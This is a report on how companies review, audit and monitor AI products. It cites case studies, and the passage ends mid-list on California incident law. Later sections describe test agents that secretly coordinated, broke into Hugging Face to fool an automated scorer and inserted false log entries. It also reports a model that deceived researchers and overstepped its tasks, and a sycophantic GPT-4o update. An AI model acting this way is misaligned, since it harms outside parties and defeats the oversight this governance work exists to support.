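Microsoft released Cowork in late March 2026 through Frontier, which its *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations* describes as an early-access channel, and made it generally available in June. Petri's *Microsoft Releases Copilot Cowork to Automate Enterprise Workflows Across Microsoft 365* lists third-party plugins and web browsing among the features added in June. Both bring in material from outside the customer's organisation, which is where prompt injection comes from. In its account of the review, Microsoft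 does not mention whether the reviewers examined these features separately. In *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post announcing its report, the company argues that organisations must be able to watch such systems and intervene, as well as assess them before deployment.

### Ethics boards and release decisions elsewhere

At IBM, employees called focal points screen AI projects in each business unit. They handle routine concerns and refer difficult cases to the company's AI Ethics Board, whose members come from different parts of IBM. A committee of senior executives oversees the board. This brings people who know the product into the review early, but the focal points work in the units whose projects they screen.

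At a frontier laboratory, a model may be dangerous before any customer uses it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reads the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The group can recommend release, stronger protection or delay, but the company's leadership decides. That version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, says that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on the law's computing thresholds.

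In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review at release could not have prevented this, because the harm happened during the company's own testing. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve security, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted one of these larger runs on 28 August under new requirements. By then it had introduced monitoring that required about 20 per cent extra computing, and it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

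OpenAI now applies checks at several points. Its employees cannot use a new model internally until it passes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) may continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

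In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-6 Astra model for more tests because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September, it released the model to a limited set of organisations first and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

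OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October, and expected the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model fell short of company standards (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

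This is strong evidence that OpenAI's review can stop a commercially important launch only weeks before the planned date, but much weaker evidence about the standard the company applies. The press accounts do not establish how often the model deceived its testers, what rate would have been acceptable or who made the final decision. California's law requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so a company that shelves a model can keep the test results private. Other developers might learn more from those results than from the results of a model that passed.

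### Ethics committees required by law in China

Chinese law requires some companies to set up an ethics review committee. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) in 2023, effective 1 December. The Measures apply to companies as well as universities, research institutes and hospitals. An organisation that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI must have an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive fields.

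The committee needs at least seven members. They must include technical experts, specialists in subjects such as ethics or law, people from outside the organisation, and both men and women. At least five must attend a full review meeting, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. The committee can approve a project, approve it once the team has made changes, ask to see a revised version or refuse it. It normally checks an approved project again within twelve months.

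Some projects also need a second review by experts whom the authorities convene. The official list has seven kinds, and three of them concern AI:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise the public or guide its opinions;
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that pose risks to safety or health.

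An organisation must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up, and register a listed project within 30 days of the project passing its second review. By 31 March each year, it must file a report on the committee's work in the previous year and another on any listed projects. The American frontier laws do not require regular reports to the authorities on the reviews themselves.

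In August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published separate draft measures for AI ethics. A company planning a project in China should check with the ministry which measures now apply to the project.

### How reviews fail

Some reviews start too late. Once a company has announced a launch date, reviewers can still ask for a filter or a warning, but they will struggle to change what the product is for or what data it uses. In 2024 Microsoft acknowledged that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the tests. The dates usually show when a review came too late to influence the main decisions, because the intake form is more recent than the first outside user or the launch announcement. Another sign is that the team could meet every condition in the last week before launch. Microsoft's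 Emerging Technologies programme, which began in 2025, tries to avoid late reviews by advising teams on new capabilities, such as long-term memory, before the company has a formal policy on them.

A reviewer may also answer to the person who wants to launch the product. If the head of a division decides the reviewer's pay and promotion, an honest objection can put both at risk. The final report may look normal, so evidence of pressure is more likely to be in the drafts, where a risk rating drops from high to medium without a new test to justify it. It is also suspicious if no disagreement ever reaches anyone outside the division. Having the product team run the tests, as Microsoft did with Cowork, is reasonable because its engineers know the system best. A central reviewer should still be able to repeat those tests and report the results to someone else.

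Even independent reviewers achieve little if the company can ignore them. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted against a trial of drones armed with the weapon. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine members of the board resigned, and Axon paused the project. The public rarely sees so clearly that a company has overruled its reviewers. More often, a company launches a product with serious objections unresolved, and no executive has signed a reason for overruling them. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, most auditors had recommended changes that the company never made, which suggests that this is common.

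A company can make all these failures easier to detect by keeping every draft, recording dissent and naming the person who made each decision. Internal auditors, who check the process separately, can then compare these records with what the company released.

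## Auditing AI inside the company

An internal audit checks whether a release review followed a sound process and whether the company kept to the resulting decision. Suppose the retailer's reviewers approved the hiring tool on condition that a recruiter read every rejected application for three months. An auditor would check whether the reviewers saw test results for older applicants before approving the tool, and whether recruiters read the rejected applications as required. The auditor would report the findings to someone outside the product team, ideally the board of directors.

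"Internal audit" has two meanings, as Schuett explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Loosely, it is any audit by a company's own employees, including a check of a single model. In corporate governance, it is a permanent department that evaluates the company's risk management and reports to the board. A company's employees can audit its models without the company having such a department, and vice versa.

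### One product in five stages

Raji and colleagues designed a procedure for auditing a single product, with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The audit runs during development and ends before launch. It measures the product against ethical principles that the company has adopted, so it can't be stricter than they are. Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented software consultancy, Company X, which has principles on transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. One of its clients, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants the camera to take a picture when the customer smiles.

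In the scoping stage, the auditors work out what the product is for and whom it might harm. The product team gives them its requirements document and confirms which principles apply. The auditors then write a social impact assessment and an ethical review. Outside experts and people from marginalised groups contribute to the review, because they may notice assumptions that all the developers share. The photo booth seems fairly harmless at this point, since the worst likely outcome is that some customers feel annoyed or excluded.

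During mapping, the auditors list the people involved, summarize the development process and the engineering, read the records of earlier versions and interview the engineers. The interviews matter because decisions that look reasonable separately, such as the choice of a dataset and the choice of a model, can cause problems together. The auditors also start a failure analysis, which shows that the booth's mistakes would affect some people more than others. The detector may miss the smiles of some autistic people, or of people from cultures with different customs about smiling in photographs.

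The auditors then use a checklist to check that the team has produced all the required documents. These include a model card and a datasheet, which records where a dataset came from and what it contains. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the team write it. They see from the model card that someone could misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet describes CelebA, the collection of face photographs used to build the detector. The collection is fairly balanced by gender, with 58 per cent women, but only 22 per cent of the people in it are over 46.

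In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the detector fail by using pictures that target weaknesses they already suspect. They find that it works less well for groups that are rare in the data, which conflicts with the fairness principle. The booth also handles faces, a kind of biometric data, so privacy is at risk. This stage produces the test results and a chart that ranks the risks.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. Company X might retrain the detector on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on, and explain on the screen how the booth stores pictures. It could then approve the product. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea borrowed from American medical device rules, and the auditors summarise them in a final report.

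Company X's other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Choosing which error to risk more often is a value judgement that can't be made from accuracy scores alone, so the auditors should ask the team to state its choice. The audit might lead Company X to delay or cancel the project.

The cases are hypothetical, so they cannot show whether such an audit finds more faults than ordinary testing. Raji and colleagues also let the company decide which systems to audit and how similar the results for different groups must be for a system to pass. A company should set the pass mark before it sees the results, because otherwise it can choose one that almost any system would meet.

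### Ranking what could go wrong

The failure analysis comes from safety engineering, where it is called "failure modes and effects analysis". Engineers list the ways a product could fail and the effects of each failure, then decide what to fix first. In an ethics audit, the auditors use the impact assessment and interviews to judge how severe each failure would be, and rely mainly on the tests to judge how likely it is.

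Raji and colleagues combine the two into a rating of high, mid or low but do not give a formula. One simple method is to rate severity and likelihood from 1 to 3 and multiply them. Here it is applied to the photo booth, with invented failures and ratings:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses the smiles of many older customers | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| A buyer uses the detector to judge employees' moods | 3 | 2 | 6 |
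| Thieves steal stored pictures of customers' faces | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The camera takes a picture while a customer is talking | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The theft and the badly timed picture have the same score, although they are not equally serious. The auditors should therefore also look at severity separately, and might require a safeguard against every failure with a severity of 3.

Likelihood ratings can also mislead. If the camera fails for 60 per cent of autistic customers, who make up 2 per cent of all customers, it fails for only 1.2 per cent of customers overall for this reason. A team that looks at the overall rate would call the problem rare, so the auditors need to rate likelihood within the affected group.

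They should also repeat the ratings after the repairs. If the booth has a button, older customers can still take a picture when the camera misses their smiles, so the severity drops from 2 to 1 and the score from 6 to 3. A button would not stop a buyer from using the detector on employees, so Company X would have to forbid that in the contract or decline to sell the detector separately.

### The three lines model

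A board learns little from an audit of one product about how the company manages risk in general. Many companies organise risk management by the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, updated in 2020. The lines are operating teams, risk and compliance staff, and internal audit. At the retailer, the recruiters and engineers who run the hiring tool would manage its risks day to day. A compliance office would advise them, monitor the tool and challenge their decisions. The audit department would check the work of both and report to the board.

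Risk and compliance staff are part of management, even if they can speak directly to the board. Internal auditors need more independence, according to the IIA (2020). The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and can meet the head without executives present. Auditors must have access to the people and data they need, and must not audit work for which they were recently responsible. If the retailer's head of audit also ran its AI compliance programme, a qualified outsider would have to audit that programme. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI works with product engineers on difficult cases, so in this model it would count as risk and compliance rather than internal audit.

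The separation is less complete in practice. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 heads of internal audit. Most reported to a board or audit committee on their audit work, but in listed and privately held companies they mostly reported to the chief financial officer on administrative matters. An executive may therefore have some influence over the audit department.

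### Internal audit at frontier developers

Schuett argues that frontier developers need an internal audit department because their boards depend too heavily on what executives tell them. Non-executive directors work part-time and cannot easily check a risk report. Internal auditors can tell them how far to trust a chief risk officer's assessment of how large the risks are.

The auditors could look for dangerous capabilities that nobody had tested for, or challenge engineers who played down worrying results from their own model. They could also check whether the company follows its safety framework. Some companies promise in their frameworks to pause development if the safeguards are inadequate. A pause is very expensive, so the people involved have a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors who attend the meetings and read the documents may notice when this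 incentive affects their judgment. Employees could also bring the auditors concerns that would be dangerous to make public.

Schuett cites OpenAI's board in 2023 as an example of a badly informed board. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. Schuett does not claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome.

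Schuett acknowledges that internal audits create friction and could delay a release by weeks or months. Executives also often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. The benefits depend on who does the auditing, and few people know both AI and auditing. He therefore wants outside auditors as well, and expects regulation will eventually be necessary.

Evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention. These links do not prove that the auditors caused the improvement, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good audit departments.

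In a version of the article updated in 2024, Schuett wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit department, judging by public information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says that companies that sign the EU's code of practice must now assign responsibility for checking how they manage systemic risk and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but can choose who does the checking. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing checks covered a developer's governance as a whole, rather than just particular models or security controls. An internal department would not satisfy Illinois's requirement for an annual independent audit.

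Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of a model, of the controls around it and of the company's governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date soonest. Governance audits are cheaper and last longer, but they can miss bad practice when the paperwork is good. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but attackers still got in through a known flaw it had failed to fix.

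Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major frontier model comes out roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. They consider yearly audits suitable for governance but suggest more frequent ones for models and fast-changing controls. When an unexpected risk appears, they suggest reviews lasting six to eight weeks. They favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists.

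### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage AI. Certifiers can check a company against it, but a company that follows it must also audit itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition, contains the full requirements.

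The company must carry out internal audits at planned intervals to check whether it follows the standard and its own rules, and whether the system works in practice. It must define the objectives, criteria and scope of each audit, choose objective and impartial auditors, and keep records of the results. When it plans the audits, it must consider the importance of each process and the results of earlier audits. If the auditors discover that the hiring tool's team skipped the required impact assessment, the company must correct the problem, look for the cause, check whether other teams have done the same, and later review whether the correction worked.

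These rules require less independence than the three lines model does. The auditors report to "relevant managers", and top management must consider the results in its review, but the standard does not require a report to the board. The company also decides how often to hold audits.

An audit under the standard examines procedures, so a company can conform even if one of its products treats people unfairly. The company must assess the risk and decide how to deal with it, but designated managers may formally accept whatever risk remains. The standard sets no limit on how much a hiring tool's results may differ between men and women.

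### AstraZeneca's ethics audit

The drug company AstraZeneca, which had more than 76,000 employees, published principles for the ethical use of data and AI in November 2020. In the last quarter of 2021 it commissioned an audit against these principles. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months, attending meetings and interviewing 18 people.

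AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit of the company's AI governance, but a professional services firm carried it out. Costanza-Chock and colleagues would call this a second-party audit. The firm examined AI governance across the company and looked more closely at selected projects. It interviewed managers and developers and reviewed sample documents, but did not test any models or inspect code or data. One employee complained that they didn't see what this had to do with AI.

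The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, or three and a half people working full time. Around four full-time staff also worked on introducing AI governance during 2020 and 2021. The company spent more than six months agreeing on the principles and another year spreading them through the business, but some employees still did not know about the detailed rules when the auditors arrived.

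Much of the difficulty lay in deciding what to audit. One manager said "We are not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analytics with standard statistics. Instead of defining AI, AstraZeneca listed examples of what its rules did and didn't cover. They didn't cover an ordinary statistical test in data analysis, but they did cover an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial. The company still had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to identify projects for close examination. This is a serious weakness, because managers have a reason not to suggest troubled projects.

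Different parts of the company also understood risk differently. Research staff worried about patients and their data, while sales staff thought about money and contracts. Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how outside suppliers had trained their systems. Mökander and Floridi conclude that the same requirements must apply to the systems a company buys as to those it builds, or it may outsource its most sensitive projects.

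The approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and encouraged business areas to develop their own procedures. The auditors learned most from open questions and follow-ups, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair. A checklist of yes-or-no questions would probably have missed much of what they learned.

The study shows that a large company can complete such an audit and change some of its procedures as a result. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any system became fairer or safer. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues draw similar lessons in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2022) and add that companies should build AI checks into procedures employees already use. Three of them worked for AstraZeneca, so their article does not independently confirm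 the study's findings.

### Whether internal auditors are ready

*Focus on the Future 2026*, Optro's survey of 213 internal audit leaders in North America and Europe, suggests that many audit departments would struggle to examine AI. Only 28 per cent of respondents were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively, and 63 per cent of organisations had not formally decided how much AI risk to accept or how to govern it (Security Informed, 2025). Auditors in those organisations have few criteria to audit against. Optro commissioned the survey and, as a vendor, may have an interest in presenting auditors as unprepared.

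More internal audit departments are also losing funding and staff. The share with budget cuts rose from 11 per cent in 2024 to 19 per cent in 2025, according to the Internal Audit Foundation, and the share that lost staff rose from 11 to 18 per cent, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*. These surveys cover internal auditors in general, but frontier developers may find it easier to pay for specialists.

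### Can employees audit their employer?

Critics object that employees cannot judge their employer impartially. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. Reporting to the board protects the auditor from the head of a product division but helps much less if the board wants a quick launch.

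Supporters reply that insiders have greater access and can examine a system before it harms anyone. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) presents external audits as a remedy for developers' subjectivity, but warns that auditing a system after deployment can delay repairs while the harm spreads. If the hiring tool rejects older applicants, it is much better to discover this before the retailer has used it on thousands of people.

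This is a good argument for internal auditors, but it does not show that only employees can do the work. AstraZeneca gave an outside firm access to its staff and documents. Anthropic asked METR, an independent evaluator, to review its internal analysis of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Gomez and colleagues note that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. Companies can give outsiders access before release, but they decide how much those outsiders see.

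Internal audits are more useful for finding and fixing problems than for convincing the public that a product is safe. A company that wants outsiders to trust its internal audits could publish the criteria, the main findings and management's response to each recommendation. It could also let an outside auditor choose some of the internal tests and repeat them on the same version of the product.

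## Monitoring after release and reviewing the finished project

Once the retailer's hiring tool is in use, its results can change even if the AI company never updates the model. The retailer may advertise different jobs, and applicants may learn which phrases score well. The retailer needs to notice such changes while the tool is running and learn from them afterwards.

### What to watch, and when to act

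The basic record is a log of every application, with the model version, the instruction in use, the score and the recruiter's decision. Without the version, nobody can tell whether scores fell because of an update or because different people applied.

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. But rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the tool is working well. Recruiters can also read a random sample of rejected applications each week and record the share they would have passed. If it rises from 4 to 9 per cent, the tool's performance has probably drifted, even if its average score has stayed the same. The retailer should also look for misuse, such as an applicant hiding instructions to the model in a CV, or a manager using the tool to choose whom to make redundant.

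Differences between groups are harder to monitor because the numbers are often small. Suppose 200 women apply each week and the tool normally passes 30 per cent of them. By chance alone, the figure will fall below 25 per cent in about three weeks of the year. If the retailer stopped the tool each time, its staff would soon distrust the alarm. A four-week average would almost never fall that far by chance, but with it the retailer might take a month to notice a real fault. The retailer could have an analyst look at the applications after a bad week, and stop the tool from rejecting people after a bad month until someone finds the reason.

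The retailer should set these thresholds before launch and name someone who can switch the tool off. OpenAI adopted a strict rule of this kind after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

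A company that uses somebody else's system also needs its own monitoring. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, its rules call for suitable monitoring, such as logs and user feedback, and a written plan for incidents. For its own products, it has standard response procedures on 13 topics. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and about one in eighteen became a full AI safety or security case, so much of the work is sorting reports.

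### A post-project review in six steps

The reviewers should start with the original aims, because people who know how a project ended tend to misremember what they expected.

1. Fix the original aims. The reviewers copy out the aims, predictions and release conditions from documents written before launch. The retailer might have expected the tool to halve recruiters' reading time, and to pass applicants over 50 at a rate within three percentage points of everyone else's.
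2. Rebuild the timeline. They start with logs, dated messages and version records, then interview people to fill the gaps. The timeline should show what each person knew at each point, as well as what happened.
3. Compare predictions with results. Perhaps reading time fell by 40 per cent, and the gap for applicants over 50 was two points in the first month but eight in the fourth.
4. Find causes. If the gap opened the week after a model update, the update probably caused it. The reviewers should then ask why nobody noticed for weeks. They might find that the contract did not require the AI company to announce updates, and that the weekly report did not break down results by age. The retailer can change both.
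5. Assign changes. Each change needs one named owner, a date and a way to tell whether it is finished. "Improve monitoring" has none of these. "By 1 March, the head of recruitment adds pass rates by age to the weekly report" has all of them.
6. Check later. After the dates have passed, someone other than the owners checks whether they made the changes and whether the age gap has closed.

This resembles the reflection stage of an internal audit, but the results come from real use instead of tests.

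Before launch, a company can schedule a routine review, for example for the end of the three months in which recruiters read every rejected application. The team can run this review, which should also cover what went well. After a failure, the company first has to contain the harm and preserve the evidence, because repairs can destroy logs. Someone from outside the team should lead the review of a failure, since the people who know most about it may have helped cause it. The law may also require the company to report the incident long before the review is finished.

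### A model that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

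OpenAI published a fuller review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

The update had passed the tests that carried most weight. Automated evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. However, some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the users' ratings over the testers' impressions. It later said this was "the wrong call".

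OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery. Because the A/B test also used thumbs-up ratings, a model trained partly to earn them was likely to do well on it, which made the test a poor check on the training.

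OpenAI had at least recorded its aim in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. But no release test measured sycophancy, so it could not block the launch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted.

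After the review, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the user figures look good. It also promised to explain known limitations when it announces minor updates. It did not name anyone responsible for these promises or set deadlines, so outsiders cannot tell whether one is overdue.

### Missing entries in an audit log

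Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Microsoft's Copilot to access files without leaving an entry in the Unified Audit Log, the central record of what users and administrators do across Microsoft 365. A business that suspected a leak could have checked this log and wrongly concluded that nobody had opened the files.

Microsoft had also recorded the activity on a separate logging platform. Its investigators analysed more than 90 million security logs to find out how far the problem extended and which customers it might have affected. They found no evidence of harm to customers and no confirmed exploitation, and the company fixed the fault.

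A second record made this inquiry possible, and other companies could keep one too. But Microsoft does not disclose when the entries were missing, what caused the fault, how many customers it identified as potentially affected or whether the second record covered the whole period. That coverage matters because a search that finds no exploitation is reassuring only if the logs would have shown it.

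### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, without any human directing them to, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private code and data. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

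Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and by 20 July it had connected them to the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that the company had missed several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the unauthorised messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found similar activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They closed the weaknesses they found and rebuilt the service, but the response leaders did not understand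 why the messages mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were communicating again.

OpenAI did not mention the decision of 27 June in the shorter post it published on the same day as the technical report. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the post it wrote that they "should have".

OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run this software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the break-in to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence that they would catch other kinds.

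### What METR could check

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for two days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. Until the third visit, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

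METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find or steal the answers, but METR concluded that they had learned to produce the answers within hours and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. They expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating and wanted to fool it, though it did not check for this.

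The motive matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which fits METR's explanation better.

The two investigations also differ on how far the agents falsified records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. All of these entries it saw were small tests. It found no case of agents successfully erasing evidence afterwards, but could not rule this out. A company that needs to rebuild a timeline from an agent's logs should keep a copy that the agent cannot reach.

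OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. METR therefore did not examine the warnings in May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It answered seven agreed questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the test contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. METR could not query the main model, which OpenAI says it has also withdrawn from its own researchers.

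OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the team missed for some time, and they often accepted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. METR saw no specific case of lying but was not confident it would have detected one.

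METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Since METR worked under an agreement with OpenAI, Costanza-Chock and colleagues would probably not call this a third-party investigation.

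METR's findings give outsiders good reason to trust the main facts about the agents' behaviour that week, but not OpenAI's account of its missed warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), confirms that the team neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked its claims. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped to validate key findings, but does not specify which ones.

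### How reviews go wrong

A team that never recorded its aims can describe almost any result as a success. If the aims are missing, reviewers should say so instead of reconstructing them from memory, and should write down aims for the next review.

Blame discourages people from revealing what they knew. When reviewing the advice given on 27 June that the test could continue, it is more useful to find out what instructions the adviser had, who else saw the alert and who had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI names no individuals in its report, and it plans clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can halt a run. Managers can deal separately with anyone who deliberately broke the rules.

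Findings often produce no changes because nobody has to act on them. OpenAI's action plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but has no named owners or due dates. Some changes are in place and others are still in development. The company may keep a more detailed list internally, and says that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee oversee the work. But outsiders cannot tell from the published plan whether a change is late.

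Other developers cannot learn from a review that stays private. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as security, and may also fear legal action. California, for example, has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Even a long published report can leave out something important. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI's report did not include the exact instructions it gave the agents. On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones.

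### Whether reviews improve later work

The best evidence for reviewing finished projects comes from outside AI. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 2013 meta-analysis, covering 46 samples and 2,136 people, found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent on average compared with control groups. In a 2005 experiment by Ellis and Davidi, soldiers improved more at navigation when they reviewed their successes as well as their failures, which supports holding reviews routinely and not only when something goes wrong. These benefits may be smaller for AI companies, because soldiers can repeat a navigation exercise the next day, while a company may have a different model and a different team by the time it launches a similar product.

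For AI, the only evidence comes from individual cases, which support different conclusions. After the problems of 5 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the agents got round the fixes within a day of testing resuming. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests, as it had promised to do in such cases after the GPT-4o review. That review may have influenced the decision, but the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier is at least as likely an explanation. Companies could produce better evidence by recording the causes each review identifies and publishing how often they recur.

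## Reporting incidents to the authorities

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack more than five weeks after tracing the attack to its own agents. Incident-reporting laws require a developer to send the authorities a short notice within days, often before it knows the cause. But these laws cover few kinds of incident, and California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

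### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the changing or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
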